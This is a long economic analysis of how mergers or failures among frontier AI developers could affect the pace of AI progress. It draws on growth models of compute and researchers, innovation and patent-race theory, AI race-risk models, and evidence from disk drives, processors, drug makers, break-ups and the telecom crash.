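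There are good reasons to doubt both estimates. For lack of data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute at every developer in every year. The calculation depends only on the ratio being constant, not on its being one-third, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed much. The second is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first also depends heavily on how they calculate compute prices. One reasonable alternative lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

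The two versions have very different implications for a merger. Suppose a merger gives a developer 3.5 times the compute but no new staff. If chips and researchers are close to perfect complements, its research hardly speeds up. In the intermediate case of σ = 1, its research effort rises by a factor of 3.5^(2/3) ≈ 2.3 if compute has about two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate. If chips and researchers are good substitutes, the gain can be larger.

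In the near-frontier version, if the merged developer makes its final training run 3.5 times as large, each near-frontier experiment also needs 3.5 times as much compute. It can then run exactly as many of these experiments as before, so the merger does not speed up the search for better methods. To benefit, the developer would have to keep its training runs smaller than its compute allows and have enough researchers to use the additional experiments.

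On the other hand, finding the best ideas may require large experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research at the University of Chicago's XLab suggesting that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, one large developer may be able to run experiments that none of five small developers could run alone.

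When Whitfill and colleagues added staff to their own forecasts, they calculated that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They seem to have swapped two weights, because they gave researchers the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute. If the weights are switched back and compute grows fourfold a year, the figure is about 47%, so their conclusion that staff make little difference still holds.

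### When AI systems do the research

Once AI systems can do a researcher's job, a developer can turn chips into researchers. Whitfill and Wu write the total research workforce as

*L* = human researchers + *A* × inference compute / *c*,

where *c* is the compute needed to run one AI researcher with the original methods. As methods improve, the same chips can run more of them. A buyer that gets a rival's chips but loses its staff would then have much less to worry about.

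It also creates a feedback loop, in which better methods supply more AI researchers, who find still better methods. A software-only acceleration occurs if this loop speeds up progress without any additional chips. When compute and researchers are substitutes, that happens if λ/β is above 1. When they are complements, the fixed supply of compute for experiments limits the acceleration, which then happens only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. In the intermediate case, Ho and Whitfill calculate that their estimates of λ/β have to be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1.

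A merger matters more if the acceleration happens. Suppose the merged developer has 3.5 times the compute of a rival, AI does all the research, and neither company adds more chips. The merged developer then makes the same series of improvements 3.5^λ times as fast, or about 2.1 times as fast with λ = 0.6. If λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so the gap between the two companies' methods keeps widening unless the rival can copy the merged developer's. The result that a merger brings a single jump and no lasting change in growth then no longer holds.

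If compute does hold research back, more chips are still valuable, but in this case because they allow more experiments. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with mild complementarity (σ of about 0.83) in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers on today's compute would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The number of experiments the chips can run sets this limit, so a developer that acquired more chips would have a higher limit.

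Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the product of three quantities to be greater than 1. The first is the return to research (λ/β), which they put at about 1. The second is the increase in research effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is the gain in points from better methods, which is about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of *A*, or 4.5 points per doubling. Each additional point would therefore have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

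To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the preceding 16 points of progress, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true rate may be even lower. But the rate also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

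### Limits of the models

Whitfill and colleagues make compute the only input to research, which rules out a software-only acceleration. They say their forecasts apply only until one begins, and the same is true of the eleven-month figure. Other models have the opposite gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concentrates on when AI can replace human researchers and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop the acceleration. Someone using either model to judge a merger must first decide whether chips or researchers are the scarcer input.

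The assumption that better methods and more training compute are interchangeable is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. They give an extreme example in which a method is of no use until the developer has enough compute to exploit it:

capability = min(*A*, *C*) × *C*.

If a developer's methods are far ahead of its compute, *C* is the smaller of the two and capability is *C*². Pooling 3.5 times the compute then raises capability 12-fold as soon as the larger training run is finished, even with no new ideas. If the developer's compute is ahead of its methods, the same merger raises capability only 3.5-fold until the methods catch up.

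## Economic theory: does competition make developers innovate more?

The growth models show what a merged developer could do with more compute, but not how hard it would try. Its effort matters because a merger's benefit eventually disappears if the combined company adds compute more slowly. Economists have long disagreed about whether a company without rivals slows down in this way, and they still disagreed when Gilbert (2006) surveyed the subject in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how an industry works, so it helps to check which assumptions fit AI.

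### The profits an invention replaces

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does. The monopolist already makes a profit, which the invention replaces with a larger one, so it gains only the difference. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units of a product at price *p*, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging 80, so it sells 20 units and earns 400. If an invention cut the unit cost to 40, the monopolist would charge 70, sell 30 units and earn 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is 60 and no firm makes a profit. An inventor could license the same invention to every firm for 20 per unit. The firms would still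 sell 40 units at 60, and the inventor would earn 800.

The monopolist's disadvantage is proportionally smaller for major inventions. If the unit cost fell to 10, the invention would be worth 1,625 to the monopolist and 2,025 to the inventor, a shortfall of 20% instead of 38%.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market. He regarded a temporary monopoly that newcomers can break as closer to competition, and frontier AI looks more like that. The replacement effect should also be weak for developers with little profit to lose. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cited observers who thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. If so, a merger between two unprofitable start-ups would create little replacement effect. Google has more to lose, because a better chatbot may draw people away from the search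 pages where it sells adverts.

Arrow accepted one reason a monopolist might have more incentive to innovate, which is that it may find it easier to keep the benefits. In the example, an inventor who lost half of the 800 to copying would have 400 left, less than the monopolist's 500. Such losses are a serious possibility in AI, where followers catch up quickly.

A monopolist can also gain more from a new product than a newcomer would, because it sets the prices of both the old and new versions, while the newcomer has to compete with the old one. This happens in one of the cases in *Product Innovation Incentives* (Chen and Schwartz, 2013), provided the new product is of higher quality. Developers usually release a new model because it is better than the last one, so this exception could easily apply to them.

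### Paying to keep a rival out

Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, considered a monopolist that newcomers can challenge. In the same example, a newcomer that patents the method with a unit cost of 40 can charge just under 60 and earn about 800, while the old monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist gets the patent first, it earns 900, so it should be willing to spend up to 900 to win, compared with the newcomer's 800. Without a challenger, the invention would be worth only 500 to it. A monopolist under threat may innovate a lot, but it loses much of its incentive to do so if the last possible challenger leaves.

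An AI leader could apply the same strategy to compute by renting chips it doesn't need to keep them from challengers. But pre-emption works best when only one company can own what the companies are competing for. A developer that discovers a better training method usually can't stop others from finding something similar, and if it buys out one challenger, it may soon face another.

The result also depends on the highest spender being certain to win. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, assumed instead that nobody knows when a discovery will come. The monopolist then keeps earning its 400 until someone succeeds, so faster research ends that income sooner, while the newcomer has no such income to lose. When the invention is important enough to give the winner most of the market, the monopolist does less research than the newcomer and wins the patent less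 than half the time. AI research is uncertain, so her version probably fits it better.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, also objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed the winner can't sell the patent. If it can, the more efficient researcher always wins the race, even if the monopolist then buys the patent. Acquihires let AI start-ups do something similar, so a ban on takeovers might discourage some people from challenging the leaders.

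### Races between several firms

In patent-race models, any number of firms can compete for the same discovery. The best known are Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a reformulation of it by Lee and Wilde (1980). In both, a firm that spends more on research is more likely to succeed in any given month. Firms in Loury's model pay the whole cost at the start, while those in Lee and Wilde's pay as they go and stop when one of them wins.

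This difference changes how each firm reacts when it has fewer rivals. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a firm must pay *h*² to make discoveries at a rate of *h* a year, either once (Loury) or every year (Lee and Wilde).

| | Four firms | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Paying at the start: each firm's rate of discovery | 0.30 a year | 0.35 a year |
| Paying at the start: expected wait for the first discovery | 10 months | 17 months |
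| Paying as they go: each firm's rate of discovery | 0.43 a year | 0.36 a year |
| Paying as they go: expected wait for the first discovery | 7 months | 17 months |

When firms pay up front, having fewer rivals makes each one try harder, because its investment is more likely to pay off. When they pay as they go, having fewer rivals also makes the race longer and the total bill larger, and each firm tries less hard. An AI developer that rents chips by the month is closer to paying as it goes, while one that has built its own data centre or signed a contract for years of capacity is closer to paying up front.

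In both models, the first discovery takes longer with two firms than with more, partly because the missing firms' labs disappear too. But in a merger, the chips and many of the researchers remain.

Both models also leave out accumulated knowledge. As *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success in these models, so no firm can pull ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions later models in which firms watch each other's progress and those that fall behind become discouraged. If AI works like this, the exit of a developer that had already given up on leading would make little difference to the leader. A merger between two followers might even make the leader work harder, because the combined company would have a better chance of catching it.

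### Close rivals and distant followers

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined arguments from both sides. Suppose the company with the best technology earns 10 and the one behind it earns nothing. If the two are level, each earns 4 when competition is mild and 1 when it is fierce. Under fierce competition, a level company therefore gains 9 by pulling ahead, rather than 6, so it innovates more to escape the competition. But a follower gains only 1 by catching up, rather than 4, which discourages it from innovating.

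As competition increases, innovation first rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U. Companies are level most of the time when competition is mild, so the escape effect is stronger. When competition is fierce, one of the level companies soon pulls ahead, the follower has little reason to catch up, and the discouragement effect is stronger.

The leading AI developers seem to be close enough for the escape effect to matter. According to Korinek and Vipra, users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models in November 2024 would have preferred OpenAI's to Google's only about 55% of the time. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that the frontier has become more crowded over time. OpenAI has also repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place. The timing of these releases is limited evidence of the escape effect, because a company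 can react to a rival by releasing something it has already built.

The discouragement effect depends on followers having to catch up before they can overtake, and on catching up costing a lot relative to what it earns. In AI, imitation makes catching up cheaper. Investors also weaken the effect when they fund years of losses in the hope of a dominant position, because the developer is then working for the payoff of 10 from leading and cares little whether being level pays 4 or 1. But if investors came to believe that no developer could stay ahead for long, they would have little reason to keep funding those losses, and the weaker developers might run out of money.

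Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017), in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation*, warn against treating a merger as a step to the left along this curve. Competition can become milder while every company still makes its own decisions, but a merger puts two labs under one management.

### What changes when two labs merge

In Federico and colleagues' model, several identical firms with one lab each try to discover the same product. A firm that succeeds alone earns the full profit. If two succeed, each earns less, and if three or more succeed, competition eliminates the profit. When two of the firms merge, the new company takes into account that success in one of its labs makes success in the other less valuable, so it puts less effort into both. The other firms respond by trying harder.

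If competition between two successful firms leaves each with very little profit, a merger reduces total effort when the expected number of successful labs before the merger is below two. In the researchers' numerical example, that number is below two in any industry with fewer than about 30 firms, which would include frontier AI.

The effect can be small, though. If five labs have the same research costs as in that example, and two successful labs split the full prize, a merger lowers each merging lab's chance of success from about 25% to 23% and raises each outside lab's to about 26%. The chance that at least one lab succeeds falls by only 0.4 percentage points, from 76%.

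The model leaves out savings from merging and spillovers between firms. It also assumes that the merged company divides its effort equally between its labs. Denicolò and Polo (2018) showed in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation* that the company can sometimes do better by closing one lab and putting all its effort into the other, because two labs may make the same discovery.

In their simplest example, two firms, each with one lab, merge into a monopoly. A lab's chance of success is the square root of its spending, so spending 1 guarantees success. If the discovery is worth 1, the merged company keeps both labs but spends less on each, and the chance of success falls from 64% to 56%. If the discovery is worth 3, the company closes one lab and spends 1 on the other, which raises the chance of success from 98% to 100% and cuts total spending by about a third. The merger makes the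 discovery more likely whenever it is worth at least 2 and the firms weren't already certain to succeed.

AI developers are pursuing very valuable discoveries, which favours Denicolò and Polo's argument that mergers can help innovation. They add that mergers are more likely to help when labs tend to succeed or fail together, as AI labs using similar methods might. On the other hand, no amount of compute guarantees a research breakthrough. Their result also requires that returns to research not diminish too quickly. They use exponents of a half and two-thirds, but Sequeira and Neves found an average of about 0.2 for λ, the closest equivalent in the growth models. An exponent that low would make keeping both labs open more attractive to a merged developer.

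In both models, the merged company often spends less on research. If it had already rented the chips, it would probably use the spare ones to serve customers or order fewer for the following year. Ordering fewer would reduce the world's total compute, even if the merger also ended some duplication.

### Whether fewer developers would try fewer ideas

Suppose a new training method has a 30% chance of working. If two labs try it, the chance of a breakthrough is still 30%, because the method works for both or for neither. If one of them tries a different method with the same odds, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Duplication therefore matters more if the second lab would otherwise have tried a different method than if it would have tried nothing.

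Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, studied how companies choose between research projects and found that a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects. More intense competition between companies that stay separate also reduces duplication, but it increases variety. On this view, less duplication isn't enough to show that a merger was good for progress.

Arrow thought pursuing several lines of research was most valuable early on, when nobody knows which is best. Researchers could then drop the less promising ones as evidence came in. He added that this requires information to flow freely between projects, which rival companies have reason to prevent. A single developer with several teams could meet that condition more easily, if its managers were willing to fund ideas they doubted.

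*The simple economics of research portfolios* similarly argues that parallel research isn't necessarily wasteful, but makes an exception for research with large economies of scale. That exception may apply to AI methods that show their value only in very large training runs.

It isn't clear how much variety AI would lose. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* found lasting differences in what each developer's models are relatively good at, even as overall performance converged. Those differences could come from different research ideas, or just from some developers spending more on coding and others on mathematics.

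### Why the industry may support only a few developers

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several can. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little. Suppose a model costs $10 billion a year to develop and $50 a year to run for each customer. A developer with 100 million customers must charge each of them $150 a year to break even, while one with 200 million can charge $100. Shortages of skilled staff, data and compute also keep newcomers out.

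Fourteen months later, the same two economists described competition among developers as fierce. By then, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. The economists took xAI's rise as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Cheap imitation and rented compute probably helped the followers, and investors covered the cost.

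Inference costs have also become harder to ignore, and because they grow with every customer, they give a large developer less of an advantage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes another possible advantage for established developers: business customers learn how to adapt a particular model to their needs. This advantage shrinks if customers can apply what they have learned to a rival's model.

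If the market has room for only two or three frontier developers, blocking a merger won't necessarily preserve competition, because the weaker company may fail anyway. Fewer competitors could also mean higher profits to spend on compute. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, modelled AI developers' energy use and found that rivalry reduces profit margins and makes developers more sensitive to energy costs. But when the potential market is large enough, margins stay high enough for two competing developers to keep scaling up. Investors' money also helps competing developers keep scaling up, so a developer is most likely to need monopoly profits for its research when outside funding runs out.

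### Models of AI developers

Most recent models of competition between AI developers include the danger of a catastrophe that would hurt all of them. This gives developers a reason to slow down, which older models of innovation lack.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the most directly relevant to mergers, because its model holds the industry's total resources fixed. Developers divide their resources between speed and safety, and being first is worth a lot. When more developers share the same resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster. Consolidation therefore slows progress even if no compute disappears. If there are more than a certain number of developers, they keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe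 would affect them whether or not they took part.

The growth models predict the opposite effect from pooling compute, but they don't explain why a merged developer would keep trying as hard. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on how developers divide their resources rather than on whether a larger developer could run experiments that smaller ones can't.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar race. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. It will accept another month's delay only if that reduces the cumulative danger by at least

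*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the harm that its speed could cause. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

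| Labs | Danger reduction needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on research | Length of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months |

In the model, the race lengthens much less than research falls, partly because compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it later on.

Gan assumes that each lab has its own compute, so when a lab disappears, its chips disappear too. If the two surviving labs instead shared the third lab's chips and still put 11% of their compute into research, the race would last about 25 months, which is still seven months longer than with three labs. However, the survivors might choose a different share once they had more compute.

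The exact figures deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan set κ so that three labs would put 50% of their compute into research, and halving κ reduces that share to 8%. The baseline also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the labs saw no danger, they would have no reason in the model to hold back, and two labs would race as hard as four. In another version, each additional lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, and each lab's research share can then fall as the number of labs rises.

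Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two developers, and they still race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the danger is high. Secrecy makes restraint harder, since a developer can build a lead before its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the danger is high and developers can't observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first. Going from five developers to two might therefore do little to slow the race if the remaining two keep their best models secret.

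Spillovers can weaken the race too. Gan calculates that three labs would take 69 months if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead by moving faster. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies sometimes delay releasing AI to learn from their rivals' experience. A merger could therefore bring some releases forward, even if it slowed research, because developers would have fewer rivals to learn from and so less reason to wait.

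## Evidence from other industries that consolidated

In theory, a merger can speed up innovation or slow it down, so it helps to look at industries where companies merged or failed, or where governments broke them up. Computer hardware is the closest parallel to AI because a few companies spent heavily to improve products that soon went out of date. Drug makers and the old telephone and chemical giants are less like AI developers, but economists could compare the companies or technologies that a merger or break-up affected with others that it didn't.

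### Hard disk drives

Over about twenty years, the number of hard disk drive makers fell from a dozen to three. Igami and Uetake (2020) used this history in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* to ask how far a high-tech industry should be allowed to consolidate. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for drive sales rose from 2,459 in 2011 to 3,832 in 2013, after the last round of mergers. Before that round, the drive makers were only slightly more concentrated than the five AI developers are when measured by compute.

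Mergers between large drive makers were too rare to study with ordinary statistics, so Igami and Uetake built a model of the industry. They estimated demand from sales and prices, and each maker's production costs from its market share, assuming that makers with lower costs sell more. In the model, a company innovates by paying to retool, which makes it more productive. Igami and Uetake then used the makers' actual decisions to merge, innovate or quit to infer roughly how much each of these must have cost them.

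The incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of makers went from one to three, and levelled off at four or five. The two economists explain in LSE Business Review that a strong company has little reason to care whether a thirteenth competitor survives, while a weak one expects to leave the market soon and so sees little point in investing.

They also reran the industry's history under different merger rules. The table gives results that Igami and Uetake (2019) presented before publication.

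| Merger rule | Mergers | Exits without a merger | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, even on monopoly | 6.1 | 6.2 | 45.5 |
| No mergers once two makers remain | 4.9 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| No mergers once three remain (closest to actual policy) | 4.2 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
| No mergers once six remain | 2.7 | 9.0 | 50.5 |

Removing the limit reduced innovations by only about 7% compared with actual policy. But this figure compares totals over the industry's whole life, when there were 5.8 makers on average even without a limit, so it understates how much innovation would fall in the years after a merger to monopoly. Stricter rules hardly kept more companies alive, since raising the limit from three makers to six prevented about 1.5 mergers, but about 1.4 more makers quit.

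Igami and Uetake concluded that stopping mergers once only three makers remain is about right. In a 2016 draft, they had put the best limit at five but found little difference in welfare between the two limits.

Igami and Uetake's (2016) model can't show whether mergers slowed the industry's best technology. The amount of data that fits on a disk doubled about every 12 months, and the model assumes this trend would continue whatever the makers did. The paper uses "innovation" to mean how well each maker kept up with the trend, which is closer to followers catching up in AI than to progress at the frontier.

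*Mergers and innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2021) measured what happened after the hard-drive industry went from five makers to three in 2011 and 2012. Seagate bought Samsung's drive business, Western Digital bought Hitachi's, and Toshiba took over part of Hitachi's production as a condition of the regulators' approval. Because no comparable industry existed, the researchers used up to 41 other companies to estimate how the three would have done without the mergers.

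R&D rose by about 2.5 percentage points of revenue at Seagate and Western Digital (Toshiba didn't have suitable figures). New patents fell at all three companies, by 44% on average. The remaining patents drew more citations relative to the companies' sales, and the researchers think the companies had stopped duplicating each other's work and filing patents just to block rivals. Seagate released about four more new models a quarter than expected, but Western Digital released about five fewer.

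Bennato and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because regulators made Western Digital keep Hitachi's business separate for years. Two companies are too few to prove this, but a merger would plausibly do little for research until the labs can work together.

### Intel without AMD

In *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated that Intel's processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, although higher prices would have left buyers $12 billion a year worse off. They studied the years from 1993 to 2004, when the two companies sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. They used prices, sales and speed tests to estimate how much buyers valued better chips and how well each company turned research spending into them, then simulated the market with Intel alone.

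This happens because processors don't wear out. Without AMD, Intel's only competition would have been the processors people already owned, and it would have had to offer something much better to persuade them to upgrade. It could also have charged more when they did. In the simulation, research spending doubles from $830 million to $1.67 billion a quarter. A 4.2% gain is a poor return on that, partly because the model lets a company advance by at most one step a quarter.

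Most AI customers pay for access to a model rather than owning it, and the developer can withdraw old models when it likes, so a monopolist in AI would face much less competition from its own past products. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, two companies innovated more than a monopolist when companies set prices without considering that today's sales reduce tomorrow's demand. Two companies also innovated more when enough new customers entered the market, because a monopolist could sell to them without persuading anyone to upgrade. Both changes make the simulated market more like the AI market.

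The effect of imitation is harder to judge. In the model, a monopolist innovated more than two competing companies if the weaker competitor could copy as easily as AMD and Intel apparently could. With 30–40% as much copying, two companies innovated more than a monopolist. With no copying, the weaker company eventually gave up and the leader then innovated less. AI developers copy each other a good deal, but nobody has measured how much in a way that would fit this model.

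The simulation also isn't a merger, because Intel gets none of AMD's engineers or factories when AMD disappears.

### Mergers between drug companies

Drug companies merge often enough for economists to compare those that merged with similar ones that didn't. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) made this comparison for mergers in Europe, using the European Commission's merger reports to identify the merging companies' rivals. Within four years of a merger, patenting had fallen by more than 40% at the merged companies and by 25% at their rivals, according to *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023).

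In the merger model of Federico and colleagues, rivals try harder after a merger, so the 25% fall is evidence against applying that model to drugs. Rivals may have made less effort because they had less competition to escape. But companies with few promising drugs may be more likely to merge, and matching them with similar companies can't fully correct for this.

Most of the decline came in fields where the merging companies had both held patents. The merged company may have given up useful research there, or only stopped duplicating work. Patent counts can't distinguish the two, and the disk-drive makers' patents fell by a similar amount while their R&D rose. Bonaimé and Wang (2022), in *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation*, found that mergers between drug companies raised prices by about 2% for roughly a year and led to more changes in labelling and manufacturing, but not to more approvals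 of new drugs.

Haucap and Stiebale conclude that the vast majority of studies of mergers between competitors find large negative effects on innovation. The evidence in Bennato and colleagues' literature review is more mixed and includes several studies in which R&D or patenting rose. The review also cites research on mobile-phone networks that may be a useful warning for AI, because it found that in concentrated markets each operator invested more but the industry as a whole did not.

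### Buying a rival to stop its research

A company may buy a start-up to end a project that threatens its own product. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across two and a half decades. When the buyer already had or was developing a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way as the start-up's drug, work on the start-up's project was 23.4% less likely to continue than when the buyer had no such drug.

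Most of this difference came from buyers that ended the project immediately. The difference was largest where the buyer had few competitors or its own patent had years left to run, the cases in which a new rival would have cost it the most money. The economists estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were meant to end a project. Without those acquisitions, the number of drug projects in development would be more than 4% higher.

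"Killer Acquisitions" tested whether buyers acquired drug start-ups for their staff. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before. An AI developer that buys a rival for its research team could also lose most of that team, although the risk may be lower because acquihires target particular people and many drug deals don't.

An AI method would be harder to suppress than a drug, because a patent can keep everyone else from selling a particular molecule. But a start-up's research could still slow down after a takeover, even if no one plans to end it. Alezra and Berquier (2024) combined records of company sales with patent data and found that acquired firms generally innovated much less afterwards.

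### Break-ups

Break-ups offer a rough test of the effects of mergers because they do the reverse, dividing one company's research among independent successors. After the Second World War, the Allies broke up IG Farben, Germany's leading chemical company, because it had been important to the war economy. Their reasons had little to do with competition, so the break-up is closer to an experiment than most antitrust cases.

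In *Competition and Innovation*, Poege (2022) compared technologies in which the 1952 break-up of IG Farben sharply reduced concentration with those it barely affected. Patenting followed the same trend in both groups before the break-up, then rose strongly in the affected technologies, even when he gave more weight to higher-quality patents, as he explains in ProMarket. German firms that had never belonged to IG Farben accounted for most of the increase.

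Poege then used supplier records for thousands of chemical products to identify which firms faced more competition from IG Farben's successors. In a summary published by Duke University (2022), he attributes the increase to technology spreading between firms, not to competition for customers.

The 1984 break-up of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had a similar effect. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) found that patenting in telecommunications rose by 19%, again because of companies unrelated to the old monopoly. Bell's successors patented less but produced as many top inventions as before. The break-up was also meant to stop Bell from shutting out competitors, so the increase may have been due more to market access than to the size of companies' labs.

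An earlier case against Bell left the company whole, but in 1956 it agreed to license all its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated that innovation building on those patents rose by 17%, mainly at young and small companies. In the published version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies and found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated that market, so free patents alone probably weren't enough to bring in competitors.

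These break-ups are better evidence about followers than about the frontier, because outsiders produced most of the additional innovation. A merger between AI developers wouldn't necessarily reduce innovation by outsiders. It would hurt them if the combined company published less or rented chips they had been using, but they could still imitate whatever it released.

### What remains after a bankruptcy

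In the studies of mergers, some company still controls the research afterwards, whereas bankruptcy can scatter it. Igami and Uetake assumed that a hard-drive maker that quit without a buyer left nothing of value, because its equipment would be obsolete within a few quarters and most of its knowledge was in its engineers' heads. This assumption makes mergers look better than failures in their model, and it is probably too pessimistic for AI, since other users would want a failed developer's chips.

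The Canadian telecom equipment maker Nortel filed for bankruptcy in January 2009 and then sold its businesses one by one. The Swedish company Ericsson bought much of Nortel's North American wireless business and offered jobs to at least 2,500 Nortel employees. In 2011 a group that included Apple and Microsoft paid $4.5 billion for about 6,000 of Nortel's patents and patent applications.

Nortel is only one company, so it can't show what usually happens to inventors, but its patents were still valuable after more than two years. An AI developer's model weights wouldn't keep their value that long, because free open-weight models would probably have overtaken them by then. The researchers would probably have found other jobs even sooner. The 22% figure from drug acquisitions suggests that many would leave even if a buyer appeared quickly.

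### Optical fibre after the telecom crash

People who expect AI infrastructure to outlast the companies that build it often point to the optical fibre laid in the late 1990s. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they had forecast. Digging the trenches was expensive but extra strands of fibre were cheap, so they laid far more than they needed, and most of it stayed unused. Better equipment also let each strand carry much more data, which added to the glut.

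Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. Global Crossing had listed about $22 billion in assets, and a Singapore company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. Shareholders and lenders lost heavily, but the cables stayed in place. The new owners could run them without earning back the original construction cost, and could put more fibre strands into use as traffic grew.

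AI chips would age much faster. Fibre lasts for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. A chip's speed is fixed when it leaves the factory. Suppose a developer with 10% of the world's compute fails and its chips stand idle for two years. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, those chips will be only about

10% / 2.6² ≈ 1.5%

of the total when somebody switches them on again. A strand of fibre left dark for the same two years could carry as much as a new one.

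Old chips also cost more to use than old fibre. According to Epoch AI, a GB200 does about 1.7 times as much computing per watt as an H100, so where electricity is scarce, a data centre owner may do better to replace working chips than to keep running them. The building and its power connection last much longer than the chips and are a closer parallel to fibre.

The fate of a failed developer's chips would depend as much on the state of the market as on the hardware. Telecom companies failed when there was far too much fibre, whereas AI chips were in short supply in 2026. If one developer failed during such a shortage, others would probably take over its chips within weeks or months. If several failed because demand for AI had collapsed, the chips might stand idle and lose most of their value before demand recovered.

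### What carries over to AI

The disk-drive study suggests that the number of competitors matters most when there are very few. If an AI developer well behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI dropped out, those three would probably have almost as much reason to innovate as before. A merger between two of the three would be riskier, because in the disk-drive industry, going from three competitors to two sharply reduced the incentive to innovate. Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers could reduce this effect if the leaders see them as serious threats.

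Buying out a challenger is less worthwhile in AI, where rivals imitate each other quickly, than in the drug industry, where a company can protect one successful product for years. The break-up studies suggest that the spread of knowledge can matter more for innovation than competition for customers. A merger that made a developer more secretive could therefore do more harm than one would expect from the developer's market share.

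None of these industries had a shortage like the one in compute, so a drive maker that quit didn't leave behind something its rivals had been struggling to buy. The studies therefore measure mainly how consolidation affects incentives and knowledge, and an estimate for AI has to add the effect of the extra chips. In the growth models, that effect is at most about eleven months of progress if all five leading developers merge. If the merged developer then advanced 7% more slowly, as in the disk-drive simulation without a merger limit, the gain would disappear in about 13 years. If it slowed by 40%, about as much as patenting fell at merged drug companies, the gain would disappear in a little over two years. Neither percentage measures progress at the frontier, but the range shows how much the result depends on the merged developer's effort.

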